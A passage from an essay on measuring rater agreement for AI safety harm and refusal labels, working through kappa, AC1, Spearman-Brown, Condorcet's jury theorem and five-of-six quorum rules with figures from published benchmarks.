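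*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced. It uses raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) instead. For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so 90% agreement always gives 0.80, and reporting PABAK next to raw agreement adds no information.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. The benchmark's Gemini judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human raters on file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. When violations are rare, a slightly negative kappa means that the judge and the raters flagged almost entirely different cases. Raw agreement was high because both passed nearly everything else, so it is weak evidence that the judge can find a violation. The paper attributes the low kappas mainly to rarity, which puts too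 much of the blame on the formula.

### A judge that found no harm

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested how readily 24 language models help people gain power or take it from others. They used a language model to judge the responses, after first comparing its verdicts with those of human raters on 60 responses. Five people shared the rating, with three voting on each response. Their kappa was 0.62 on whether the response was a refusal and 0.42 on whether it was harmful.

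The human majority marked 6 of the 60 responses as harmful and the judge marked none, so they agreed on 54, or 90%. The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful responses it caught, was 0%. Its *specificity*, the share of harmless responses it passed, was 100%. Kappa was 0, as it always is when one rater gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, because observed and expected agreement are then equal.

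For the same counts, AC1 is 0.89 and PABAK is 0.80. All the statistics preferred in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* would therefore have looked excellent for a judge that found nothing. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently language models repeat their own ratings, uses a more helpful measure, *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The PowerBench judge would score 50% on it, the same as random guessing.

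Martorell and colleagues concluded that they had not validated the judge's harm verdicts and left them out of their results. They were right to leave them out, although six harmful responses are too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well. A judge that normally catches a third of harmful responses would miss all six about 9% of the time. They chose the sample so that about half the responses were refusals, which are rarely harmful. Checking the harm verdicts would require a sample with many more responses that people suspect are harmful.

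The other five judge models tested had harm kappas between −0.03 and 0.47. The best of them, GPT-5.4 nano, agreed with the human majority about as well as the human raters agreed with one another, but a few changed votes could move its kappa a lot.

### Where the customary cut-offs come from

Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and offered them as an aid to discussing one medical example. Ganguli and colleagues' 0.55 is "moderate" on this scale, though they described it as "poor to fair".

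The Landis and Koch label also depends on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") on the same diagnoses. A paper that switches from kappa to AC1 but keeps the scale can therefore report a higher level of agreement for the same ratings. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1.

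A stricter convention sets the threshold at 0.8 and allows tentative conclusions from values down to 0.667. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.8 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as news reports. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged computational linguists to adopt kappa from content analysis, and they adopted the cut-off too. But they mostly wanted labels for training and testing classifiers, a use the 1980 remark did not cover.

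Reidsma and Carletta tested the cut-off with simulated data. They generated 3,000 items whose correct labels they knew, then corrupted the labels to imitate careless or biased raters. They trained a classifier on the corrupted labels of 2,000 items and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels.

Random mistakes did little harm. Even at low kappas, the classifier learned the real pattern and scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated raters overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too. The corrupted test labels contained the same error, so its score against them was too high. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the real pattern was very strong, but it could happen even above 0.8 when the pattern was weak.

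Harm labelling seems especially prone to systematic errors. If raters mark every question about drugs as harmful, including questions about safe doses, a guard model can easily learn that rule, and it would then score well on a test set labelled by the same raters. This could happen even with a kappa of 0.8, while a dataset with a kappa of 0.5 and scattered mistakes might train a good classifier, so no single kappa cut-off works for both cases.

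### What a coefficient cannot show

An agreement coefficient can't reveal a mistake that all the raters share, as with the six who had never seen the word "fullz". Ganguli and colleagues worried that their crowdworkers might not know enough chemistry or weapons engineering to tell whether instructions for methamphetamine or a bomb would work. Language models can also be consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes models that gave nearly the same verdicts when they judged the same items again (alpha above 0.95) but were severely biased by the order in which they saw the answers.

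It also doesn't show which items are in dispute. Suppose six raters judge 18 requests. In the first case, one rater dissents on every request, and the majority calls nine harmful and nine harmless. In the second, the raters are unanimous on eight requests, four each way, and split 3–3 on the other ten. Raw agreement is 67% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33 in both cases, but a majority vote settles all 18 requests in the first and only eight in the second.

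Agreement also does not measure whether the policy is good. If one company forbids all help with lock picking and another allows it, well-trained raters within each company could reach a kappa of 0.9 while the two groups give the same requests opposite labels.

### What a paper should report

The vote count for every item, such as 5–1 or 3–3, is the most useful thing a paper can publish. Readers can use these counts to calculate raw agreement, Fleiss' kappa, alpha and AC1, and to see which items raters disagreed on. Anonymous rater codes would also let readers check whether a few people caused most of the disagreement. The paper should state how many raters judged each item as well as how many worked on the project.

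If a project can't release the votes, it should at least report raw agreement, a named chance-corrected coefficient and the share of each label for each question. The label shares let readers check the other numbers. In MetaHarm, for example, the trained students' raw agreement of 88% and kappa of 0.37 are consistent only if about 89% of the labels on videos that two students judged were "harmful". The share across the students' labels was 77.8%, so either the videos used to check agreement were unusual or the published figures average several results. When one of the raters is a guard model or an AI judge, sensitivity and specificity are also essential.

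Agreement coefficients from small samples also need a margin of error. The PowerBench judge's kappa for refusals was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.90, which spans three of the Landis and Koch grades. Researchers often calculate such an interval with the *bootstrap*. They draw items at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, recalculate the coefficient, and do this several hundred times to see how much it varies.

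Finally, researchers should report agreement as it was before they removed any items or raters. If the project with six raters and five requests deletes the two requests on which fewer than five raters agreed, raw agreement on the remaining three is 78%, and Fleiss' kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.50. Agreement goes from "fair" to "moderate" even though no votes changed. The higher figure is correct for the three remaining requests, but it doesn't measure how well people agree on the kind of request the project set out to label.

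## How many raters an item needs

Three raters per item was the usual number in language technology before most refusal benchmarks existed. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments from a major 2019 conference where people scored systems on a rating scale. In 57% of the experiments each item had three ratings, and in 34% the researchers didn't report the number. Three is appealing because it is the smallest panel in which a majority can outvote one mistaken rater.

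Harm datasets often use three raters per item. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, had three people check 100 requests that were meant to be harmless, and nobody saw any harm in 97 of them. Other datasets use panels of different sizes. *AutoBencher* (2024) had at least two crowdworkers rate the harmfulness of each generated request. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, used five reviewers per request and kept a request if four accepted it.

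For *SORRY-Bench*, a refusal benchmark by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), six of the researchers labelled 7,040 model responses as refusals or compliance. According to the appendix, they divided the benchmark's 440 requests among themselves, so each response got one vote, although the main text reads as if all six judged every response.

Panel size can also differ within a project. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test set of about 1,100 harmless requests that look harmful, with three raters judging each one. To check an automatic judge, they had nine raters judge each of 500 model responses. The automatic judge matched the majority 92.5% of the time.

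Two projects used far larger panels to study disagreement itself. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used requests chosen to include many borderline cases.

| Source | Items | People | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 7,040 responses | 6 researchers | 1 |
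| *AutoBencher* | generated requests | Mechanical Turk workers | at least 2 |
| Rao and colleagues | 1,725 request-response pairs (WildGuardTest) | Prolific workers | 3 |
| Martorell and colleagues | 60 responses (PowerBench) | 5 annotators | 3 |
| *FVH-Bench* | requests for images | reviewers | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 500 responses | annotators | 9 |
| Aroyo and colleagues, larger set | 990 conversations | 173 raters in the US and India | about 70 |
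| Aroyo and colleagues, smaller set | 350 conversations | 123 US raters | 123 (104 after quality checks) |
| Li and colleagues | 150 requests | 100 Prolific workers | 100 |

A large panel makes sense if the aim is to find out how divided people are. Suppose half of all potential raters would call a request harmful. A random panel of 100 would usually estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, and a panel of 20 to within about 22. A panel of three can only produce estimates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarization improve only slightly beyond 20 raters per item. The best number of raters can be higher for comparing models. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), it rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset once the analysis allowed for each rater's habits.

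Most harm datasets need only one final label per item, so the number of raters needed depends on how much steadier each extra vote makes that label.

### The reliability of a combined label

Kappa and alpha measure how well individual raters agree, but most datasets publish a label that combines several votes. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argued that projects should also report the reliability of the combined labels. They defined *k-rater reliability* as the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of combined labels, each from a separate panel of k raters.

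Researchers tested whether averaged scores are more reliable than single ones using WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity of meaning. They collected two new sets of 13 scores per pair on Mechanical Turk. Agreement between the two sets, measured by alpha, was 0.574 when they compared one score from each and 0.940 when they compared the averages of all 13. Single scores had mediocre reliability by the usual standards, but the averages, which are what researchers use, were highly reproducible.

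Few projects can afford to do all their labelling twice. The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, predicts the result instead. Suppose a share r of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between items, and the remaining 1 − r is noise that is independent from rater to rater. Averaging k ratings leaves the differences between items intact but divides the noise by k, so the reliability of the average is

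$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For WordSim-353, r = 0.574 and k = 13 give 0.946, very close to the measured 0.940.

Applying the formula to harm labels requires substituting kappa or alpha for r, which is a reasonable approximation for yes-or-no votes. The table shows the results for three levels of agreement from real projects: 0.21 for the crowdworkers who labelled YouTube videos for MetaHarm, 0.55 for request harm in WildGuardTest, and 0.905 for refusals in SORRY-Bench.

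| Raters per item | MetaHarm crowd | WildGuardTest, request harm | SORRY-Bench, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Extra raters help most when an item has few raters. Going from one rater to three raises WildGuardTest's reliability by 0.24, while going from three to six raises it by only 0.09. MetaHarm would need about 15 crowd raters per video to reach a reliability of 0.80, five times as many as it had.

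The SORRY-Bench figure comes from 100 responses that all six researchers labelled, and it makes their decision to use one vote per response look sensible. By this measure, one researcher judging refusals was slightly more reliable than six WildGuardTest raters judging harm. The researchers followed a simple rule, choosing "compliance" if the response contained substantial content that directly resolved the request. Because the rule was their own, outsiders might agree less. Labelling with one vote per response took about 50 hours, and three votes would have taken about 150.

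### Averages and majority votes

The Spearman-Brown formula applies to averaged ratings, but harm datasets usually use a majority vote. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes, and the difference between averages and majority votes can be large. Here are two invented pools of requests, each with a kappa of 0.55 and half of its votes "harmful".

If every request in a pool has a right answer and each rater independently gets 13% of them wrong, the majority votes of two separate groups of three raters would agree with a reliability of 0.83, slightly above the formula's 0.79.

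In the other pool, raters are unanimous on 55% of the requests and evenly divided on the rest. The majority on a divided request depends on who happens to be on the panel, whether it has three members or 101, so the reliability of the majority label stays at 0.55. Averages do become more reliable as the panel grows, because a large panel reliably shows that about half of people think a divided request is harmful, which a majority label doesn't record.

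Real pools probably fall somewhere between these two, and kappa can't show where. Projects with many votes per item can find out by drawing two small panels at random from each item's votes and comparing their majority labels. Aroyo and colleagues wanted their data to allow this kind of resampling.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer out of two, and each of n voters independently gets it right with probability p. For odd n, the majority is right with probability

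$$\sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

If raters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the panel grows. With raters who are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a panel of three, 84% in a panel of five and 90% in a panel of nine. If raters are right less than half the time, larger panels do worse. With raters who are right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time in a panel of three and 27% in a panel of nine.

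Under simple majority rule with ties settled by a coin toss, an even panel is no more accurate than a panel with one fewer rater. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a panel of five or six reaches the right label 84% of the time.

Raters need to be better than chance on the request in question, not just on average. If most of them don't know the word "fullz", for example, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label. MetaHarm may have had this problem on a large scale, because if the trained students were right, the crowd majority was wrong about most of the harmless videos. Fifteen workers per video might have raised the reliability to 0.80, but mostly by repeating the same mistakes.

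The theorem also assumes there is a right answer. If the policy doesn't supply one, a larger panel only gives a better estimate of what most people in the rater pool think.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

Raters' errors are rarely independent. People who read the same ambiguous instruction, train with the same vendor or consult the same chatbot will tend to go wrong on the same requests. If every pair of raters has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of k votes, as derived in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), is

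$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The *effective number of raters*, k_eff, is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance as the actual raters' average. If the correlation between raters, ρ, is 0.2, six raters are equivalent to three independent ones, and 15 are equivalent to about four. However many raters the project hires, k_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, which is five in this example.

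The value ρ = 0.2 is only an illustration, since measuring ρ requires trusted labels that show when each rater is wrong. Repeated answers from one language model are an extreme case of correlated errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings on one benchmark.

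Making raters less alike can help more than adding raters. Doubling the panel from six to twelve at a correlation of 0.2 raises the effective number of raters from 3 to 3.75. Keeping six raters but halving the correlation to 0.1 raises it to 4. A project might lower the correlation by recruiting from two marketplaces or by adding people who know fraudsters' slang.

Mistakes that raters share raise kappa, so the Spearman-Brown formula counts them as real differences between items. A predicted reliability of 0.88 for six raters therefore means only that another six raters from the same pool would probably produce similar labels, including the same errors.

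*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number is limited because it describes averages, while the accuracy of a majority depends on how the errors are correlated. If raters are right 70% of the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.2 if they all copied one answer on a random fifth of requests and judged the rest independently. If the copied answer were also right 70% of the time, a very large panel would be right on 94% of requests. The same accuracy and correlation could also arise if each rater were right 80% of the time on most requests but only 30% of the time on a difficult fifth. A very large panel would then be wrong on nearly all the difficult requests and right on at most 80% of requests overall, whereas five independent raters who were each right 70% of the time would reach 84%.

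The difficult fifth of requests are the more worrying case for harm labels, because more votes can't settle them. They need a clearer policy or someone with the relevant knowledge.

### Adding raters only where the first ones disagree

A project can save money by starting with two raters and adding more only if they disagree. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on securing AI systems that look up documents, used this method to classify papers. Two trained annotators coded each paper, and another reviewer settled any disagreement. The first two agreed 89.8% of the time on the main question, so about one decision in ten needed another person. (The true agreement may be lower, because the published data count a pair as agreeing unless someone logged a disagreement.)

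For a majority of three, asking the third rater only when the first two disagree saves votes without changing any yes-or-no label, provided that the third rater judges independently. Once two raters agree, a third can't outvote them. At a kappa of 0.55 in an evenly split pool, two raters agree on 77.5% of requests, so the project needs an average of 2.2 votes per request instead of 3.

The savings can also pay for larger panels on disputed requests. Suppose a project accepts the label if the first two raters agree, and otherwise collects three more votes and takes the majority of five. This takes 2.7 votes per request on average, so it costs less than a fixed panel of three. If every request has a right answer and each rater independently makes mistakes 13% of the time, 2.7% of the labels will be wrong, compared with 4.6% for the fixed panel.

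However, this method hides much of the division when people genuinely disagree. In the pool where raters are unanimous on 55% of requests and evenly split on the rest, the first two votes will match on half of the divided requests. The project will record these as 2–0, just like the unanimous requests, and they will make up 29% of all 2–0 results. A request also gets no further review if the first two raters make the same mistake.

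The extra votes can also distort the agreement figures. Disputed requests have more votes, so a coefficient that pools all pairs of votes gives these requests too much weight and makes agreement look worse than it is. Using only the first two votes on every request avoids this. Raters who know they are settling a dispute may also judge differently, so the project shouldn't tell them. The project can estimate how much disagreement it has missed by sending a random sample of requests to the full panel of five, even when the first two raters agree.

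## What a five-of-six quorum does to the labels

A five-of-six quorum is stricter than a simple majority but, unlike unanimity, allows one dissenting vote. Projects can use it in two ways.

Under a *two-sided* quorum, either label needs five votes, and the project drops undecided items. Under a *one-sided* quorum, five "harmful" votes make an item harmful, and everything else counts as harmless. Both rules produce the same harmful labels and differ only on votes of 4–2, 3–3 and 2–4, such as the vote on the cruel joke about the boss's weight. By itself, the sentence "we required five of six votes for a harmful label" could describe either rule.

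### Datasets with similar rules

No published safety dataset seems to use a five-of-six quorum, and strict quorums of any kind are unusual. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Dataset creators who combined several people's labels into one mostly used a majority vote.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the closest match, ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios for testing a model's moral judgment. For three of its five parts, five Mechanical Turk workers relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. For the part on character traits, all three workers had to agree. For longer dilemmas from a Reddit forum, at least 95% of the votes had to match. The researchers also set aside dilemmas on which the votes were within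 ten points of an even split, and used them to test whether a model could detect disagreement. Researchers still use ETHICS, for example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

*HateCheck* (2020), a test for hate-speech classifiers, shows that a quorum removes few items when the items are clear. The researchers wrote 3,901 short test cases, each with an intended label, and five trained annotators judged every case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases, and the other 22 failed. The researchers then removed every other case built from the same sentence templates, to avoid leaving some targets of hate with fewer cases than others. This brought the total removed to 173.

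Model responses are less clear-cut. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) had three people judge each of about 1,000 responses as safe, unsafe or uncertain. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) had three annotators judge 175 items to test whether a model that handles images and text had become safer. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) used three language models instead of people to label 138,000 online comments from Singapore, and trained a guard model only on comments where all three agreed.

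| Source | Rule | Items without a label |
|---|---|---|
| *HateCheck* | four of five | 0.6% |
| *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* | two of three | 2.7% |
| Same votes | three of three | 27% |
| *One Modality to Forget Them All* | two of three | 7% |
| Same votes | three of three | 37% |
| Foo and Khoo | three of three (models) | 28% |

Moving from a majority to unanimity multiplied the undecided items by five in one project and by ten in the other.

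### Real votes out of six

A five-of-six rule can be applied to the vote counts from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. The participant who submitted a prompt and its image called the pair unsafe, and five raters trained in safety policy then judged it. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) published the counts in *Whose View of Safety?* when they selected 1,000 pairs for a study of disagreement.

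| "Unsafe" votes out of six | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection (5,219 pairs) | 1,768 | 447 | 219 | 196 | 281 | 2,308 |
| Selected pairs (1,000) | 366 | 228 | 165 | 134 | 52 | 55 |

A two-sided quorum of five would label 2,589 pairs in the whole collection unsafe and 1,768 safe, and leave 862 (16.5%) undecided. Among the selected pairs, it would leave 52.7% undecided, because Rastogi and colleagues chose the ones with the most divided votes. The share of undecided pairs therefore depends on how the pairs were chosen as well as on the quorum rule.

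A one-sided quorum would label the 862 undecided pairs safe. In 196 of them, three of the five trained raters had voted "unsafe".

The submitter's vote also makes the rule lopsided, because it is always "unsafe". Four of the five trained raters are enough to label a pair unsafe, but a single "unsafe" vote from any of them prevents a "safe" label. If the rule were unanimity, no pair could ever be labelled safe. Ignoring the submitter and requiring four of the five trained raters would leave only 415 pairs (8%) undecided. (The raters could also answer "unsure", and the published counts don't separate those answers from "safe".)

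### Six independent raters and one right answer

To see what the quorum does in general, suppose every item has one right label, each rater finds it with probability p, and the raters' mistakes are independent. There are six ways for exactly one rater to be wrong, each with probability $p^5(1-p)$, and one way for all six to be right. The right label therefore reaches the quorum with probability

$$6p^5(1-p) + p^6.$$

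Swapping p and 1 − p gives the probability that the wrong label reaches it. The item is otherwise undecided.

| Rater accuracy | Votes required | Right label | Wrong label | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | four of six | 74% | 7.0% | 19% |
| 70% | five of six | 42% | 1.1% | 57% |
| 70% | six of six | 12% | 0.07% | 88% |
| 80% | four of six | 90% | 1.7% | 8% |
| 80% | five of six | 66% | 0.16% | 34% |
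| 80% | six of six | 26% | 0.006% | 74% |
| 90% | four of six | 98% | 0.13% | 1.5% |
| 90% | five of six | 89% | 0.006% | 11% |
| 90% | six of six | 53% | 0.0001% | 47% |

A five-of-six quorum removes most of the wrong labels, but with mediocre raters it removes many more right ones. At 70% rater accuracy, raising the quorum from four votes to five prevents about 6 wrong labels per 100 items and loses 32 right ones. The share of labels that are wrong falls from 8.6% to 2.5%.

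If all six raters guessed at random with even odds, at least five would vote "harmful" 10.9% of the time and at least five would vote "harmless" equally often, so a quorum that accepts either label would still label 22% of the items.

Under the same assumptions, and if raters are equally accurate on harmful and harmless items, the strength of a vote depends only on its margin. Each dissenting vote cancels one vote for the winning label, and each remaining vote multiplies the odds that the winning label is correct by p/(1 − p). With 80% accuracy, that factor is 4, so a 5–1 vote multiplies the odds by 256 and a 4–2 vote by only 16. A 4–1 vote, the weakest that ETHICS accepted from its panels of five, is as strong as a 3–0 vote. The percentage of votes a rule requires therefore doesn't show how strict the rule is, because 100% of three votes is weaker evidence than 83% of six.

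If raters find one kind of item harder to label, a two-sided quorum also changes the proportions of harmful and harmless items in the dataset. Suppose raters recognise harmful requests 70% of the time and harmless ones 90% of the time. In a pool that is half harmful, only about a third of the labelled requests will be labelled harmful, because so many of the harmful ones fail to reach the quorum for either label.

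The Adversarial Nibbler votes show that raters are more accurate on some items than on others. If the five trained raters had made independent mistakes at a constant rate, the numbers of 5–0 and 4–1 votes would imply about 60 votes of 3–2, even with separate error rates for safe and unsafe images. There were 415, so some images were evidently much harder to judge, or more open to dispute, than others. The undecided images are therefore mostly of this kind, rather than easy ones that two raters got wrong.

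### When harmful requests are rare

A strict quorum is most useful when harmful requests are rare, for example in ordinary user traffic, because most rating mistakes are then false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and raters are right 80% of the time, again independently. A rater who labelled all 10,000 would, on average, miss 20 harmful requests and wrongly flag 1,980 harmless ones.

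| Votes required | Harmful requests labelled harmful | Harmless requests labelled harmful | "Harmful" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| two of three | 90 | 1,030 | 8% |
| four of six | 90 | 168 | 35% |
| five of six | 66 | 16 | 81% |
| six of six | 26 | about 1 | 98% |

Under the usual two-of-three rule, more than nine in ten "harmful" labels would be wrong. Under five of six, most would be right, but the rule would miss 34 of the 100 harmful requests. If half the requests in the pool were harmful, 90% of "harmful" labels would be right under two of three and 98% under four of six, so requiring a fifth vote would gain very little.

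Prevalence has the opposite effect under a one-sided quorum, which labels harmful requests "harmless" if they miss the quorum. Among 10,000 ordinary requests, the 34 that do so make up only 0.3% of everything labelled harmless. In an evenly split pool, 26% of the "harmless" labels would be wrong, compared with 0.2% under a two-sided quorum. A balanced benchmark built with a one-sided quorum would therefore include many "safe" requests that models should refuse.

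A strict quorum can remove most of the labels in a rare category. Zhang, Ren and de Rijke (2020), in *Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses*, describe an earlier collection of 24,802 tweets. A majority of annotators marked 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but the vote was unanimous for only 1.3%. Requiring unanimity would therefore discard about three quarters of the hate-speech labels. Many of these may have been false alarms, as the calculation for rare items predicts. But annotators could also choose "offensive but not hate speech", so some of the discarded tweets may be real hate speech that one person put in the milder category. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

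### Mistakes that all six raters share

The 81% figure assumes that raters make mistakes independently, and it falls quickly if they don't. Suppose that on one request in every hundred, all six raters give the same answer, perhaps because an unclear instruction leads them to it. That shared answer is right 80% of the time, as any single rater's would be, and the raters judge the other 99 requests independently. In the pool with 1% harmful requests, the share of "harmful" labels that are correct under five of six then falls from 81% to 65%. If the raters share an answer on one request in five, it falls to 14%.

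Requiring unanimity makes the "harmful" labels less accurate than a five-of-six quorum does. With shared answers on one request in a hundred, only 57% of the unanimous "harmful" labels are right. Harmful requests that the raters judge independently often lose a vote or two, so the stricter rule excludes more of them, while shared mistakes pass any quorum.

Adversarial Nibbler's trained raters may have shared some mistakes. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compared them with a demographically mixed pool of raters on 1,000 pairs chosen for disagreement. For 25% of the images, most of the trained raters said "safe" and the mixed pool said "unsafe". The gap was widest on images that reflect social biases. Whether the trained raters were wrong depends on the policy, but more votes from the same group would probably have confirmed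 their labels.

A quorum also needs individual votes that carry some information. Jo and Wojcieszak believe taking a majority of three partly made up for the low agreement among MetaHarm's crowdworkers. The majority vote could smooth out some random variation, but it marked harmless videos as harmful almost as often as it marked harmful ones. A stricter quorum would have lowered both rates by similar amounts, leaving fewer videos marked as harmful and labels that were hardly more informative.

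### Requests that divide people

Many requests may have no single right label. Suppose 70% of potential raters would call a certain request harmful after reading it carefully, and the rest would read it just as carefully and disagree. Six raters drawn at random will reach the quorum for "harmful" 42% of the time. The calculation is the same as for raters with 70% accuracy, but p is now the share of potential raters who consider the request harmful, and those who disagree aren't making a mistake.

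| Would call it harmful | Labelled harmful | Undecided | Labelled harmless | Two panels differ on whether it is labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 78% | 11% | 19% |
| 60% | 23% | 73% | 4% | 36% |
| 70% | 42% | 57% | 1% | 49% |
| 80% | 66% | 34% | 0.2% | 45% |
| 90% | 89% | 11% | under 0.01% | 20% |
| 95% | 97% | 3% | under 0.01% | 6% |

If the project repeated the labelling with six new raters, the two panels would give different labels 49% of the time to the request that 70% of raters consider harmful. If each panel tossed a coin instead, their labels would differ 50% of the time.

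Under a one-sided quorum, the request's label would switch between "harmful" and "harmless". Under a two-sided quorum, the request would mostly switch between being labelled "harmful" and being missing, with under a 1% chance that two panels give it opposite labels. Two projects could therefore apply the same two-sided rule to the same pool and rarely contradict each other, but still publish noticeably different sets of requests.

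No quorum avoids this problem, because each has some level of support at which a request is as likely to meet the quorum as to miss it. That level is about 58% for a simple majority of six and about 74% for five of six. A stricter rule makes the result more predictable for evenly divided requests, which nearly always stay undecided. It makes the result less predictable for requests with fairly broad support.

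Repeat labelling of real requests also changes many labels. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, the larger collection to which WildGuardTest belongs, and reached the original label on 72.5% of them. Another 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Language models supplied many of the original labels, so this is not a clean test of reproducibility. The paper suggests that disguised requests may have misled the automatic labellers more often than people. Consistent with this, safe-to-harmful changes were more common among prompts with jailbreak wording (18.7%) than among plain ones (7.0%).

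A 5–1 vote is also weak evidence about what people in general think. If every level of support from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, a 5–1 vote leaves a 95% chance that between 42% and 96% of the rater population would call the request harmful, and a 6% chance that most would call it harmless. Li and colleagues used 100 raters for each request in PluriHarms. With that many raters and the same proportion of votes, the range would be roughly 74% to 89%. Six votes are therefore too few to justify describing a dataset's five-of-six labels as "consensus".

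### Predicting undecided items from kappa

A project can estimate how many items a quorum would leave undecided before paying for six votes on each. If the pool is evenly split between harmful and harmless, and each rater independently finds the one right label with probability p, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Chance agreement is one half, so

$$\kappa = 2\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right) - 1 = (2p-1)^2.$$

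Rao and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.55 for request harm in WildGuardTest. This gives a p of about 0.87, so a five-of-six quorum would leave about 18% of the requests undecided. It would leave 7% undecided for refusal (kappa 0.72) and 21% for response harm (kappa 0.50), although assuming an even split may be far off for those two questions.

The 18% is probably too low, because it assumes that every request is equally hard. In the pool from the discussion of panel sizes, where raters are unanimous on 55% of requests and evenly divided on the rest, kappa is also 0.55. A five-of-six quorum would leave 35% of that pool undecided. It would also label 22% of the divided requests, but those labels would depend only on who was on the panel, and they would make up 15% of the finished dataset. Collecting six votes on each of a few hundred requests would give a better estimate, because it would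 show how many requests split 4–2 or 3–3.

### Why agreement looks better after filtering

Deleting undecided items raises the agreement figures, as it did with the five invented requests. Under a five-of-six quorum, each remaining item has at most one dissenting vote, so at least 10 of its 15 rater pairs agree. Raw agreement therefore can't be lower than 67%, however bad the raters are.

The table shows how the quorum affects three invented pools, each with equal numbers of "harmful" and "harmless" votes. The last column shows what the kappa would be if new raters from the same population judged the requests that passed.

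| Pool | Kappa before filtering | Undecided | Kappa of the same votes after filtering | Kappa of new raters on the remaining requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters toss coins | 0 | 78% | 0.43 | 0 |
| Each rater is wrong on 13% of requests | 0.55 | 18% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Unanimous on 55%, evenly divided on 45% | 0.55 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Raters who toss coins reach a kappa of 0.43 after filtering, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, because the quorum selects the requests on which the coins happened to match. In the second pool, the increase from 0.55 to 0.69 is just as illusory, since the raters are no more accurate on the remaining requests than on the others. In the third, some of the increase is real because the quorum removes many divided requests, but a reader who sees only the 0.91 can't tell that about one label in seven is arbitrary.

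Some projects calculate agreement after removing items. *SGHateCheck* (2024), a hate-speech test for the languages of Singapore, excluded cases without a majority and cases whose label did not match the intended one. It then calculated Krippendorff's alpha on the remaining cases, and alpha exceeded 0.667 for every language. Each Tamil case had only two annotators, so excluding cases without a majority removed every disagreement and guaranteed perfect agreement on the rest.

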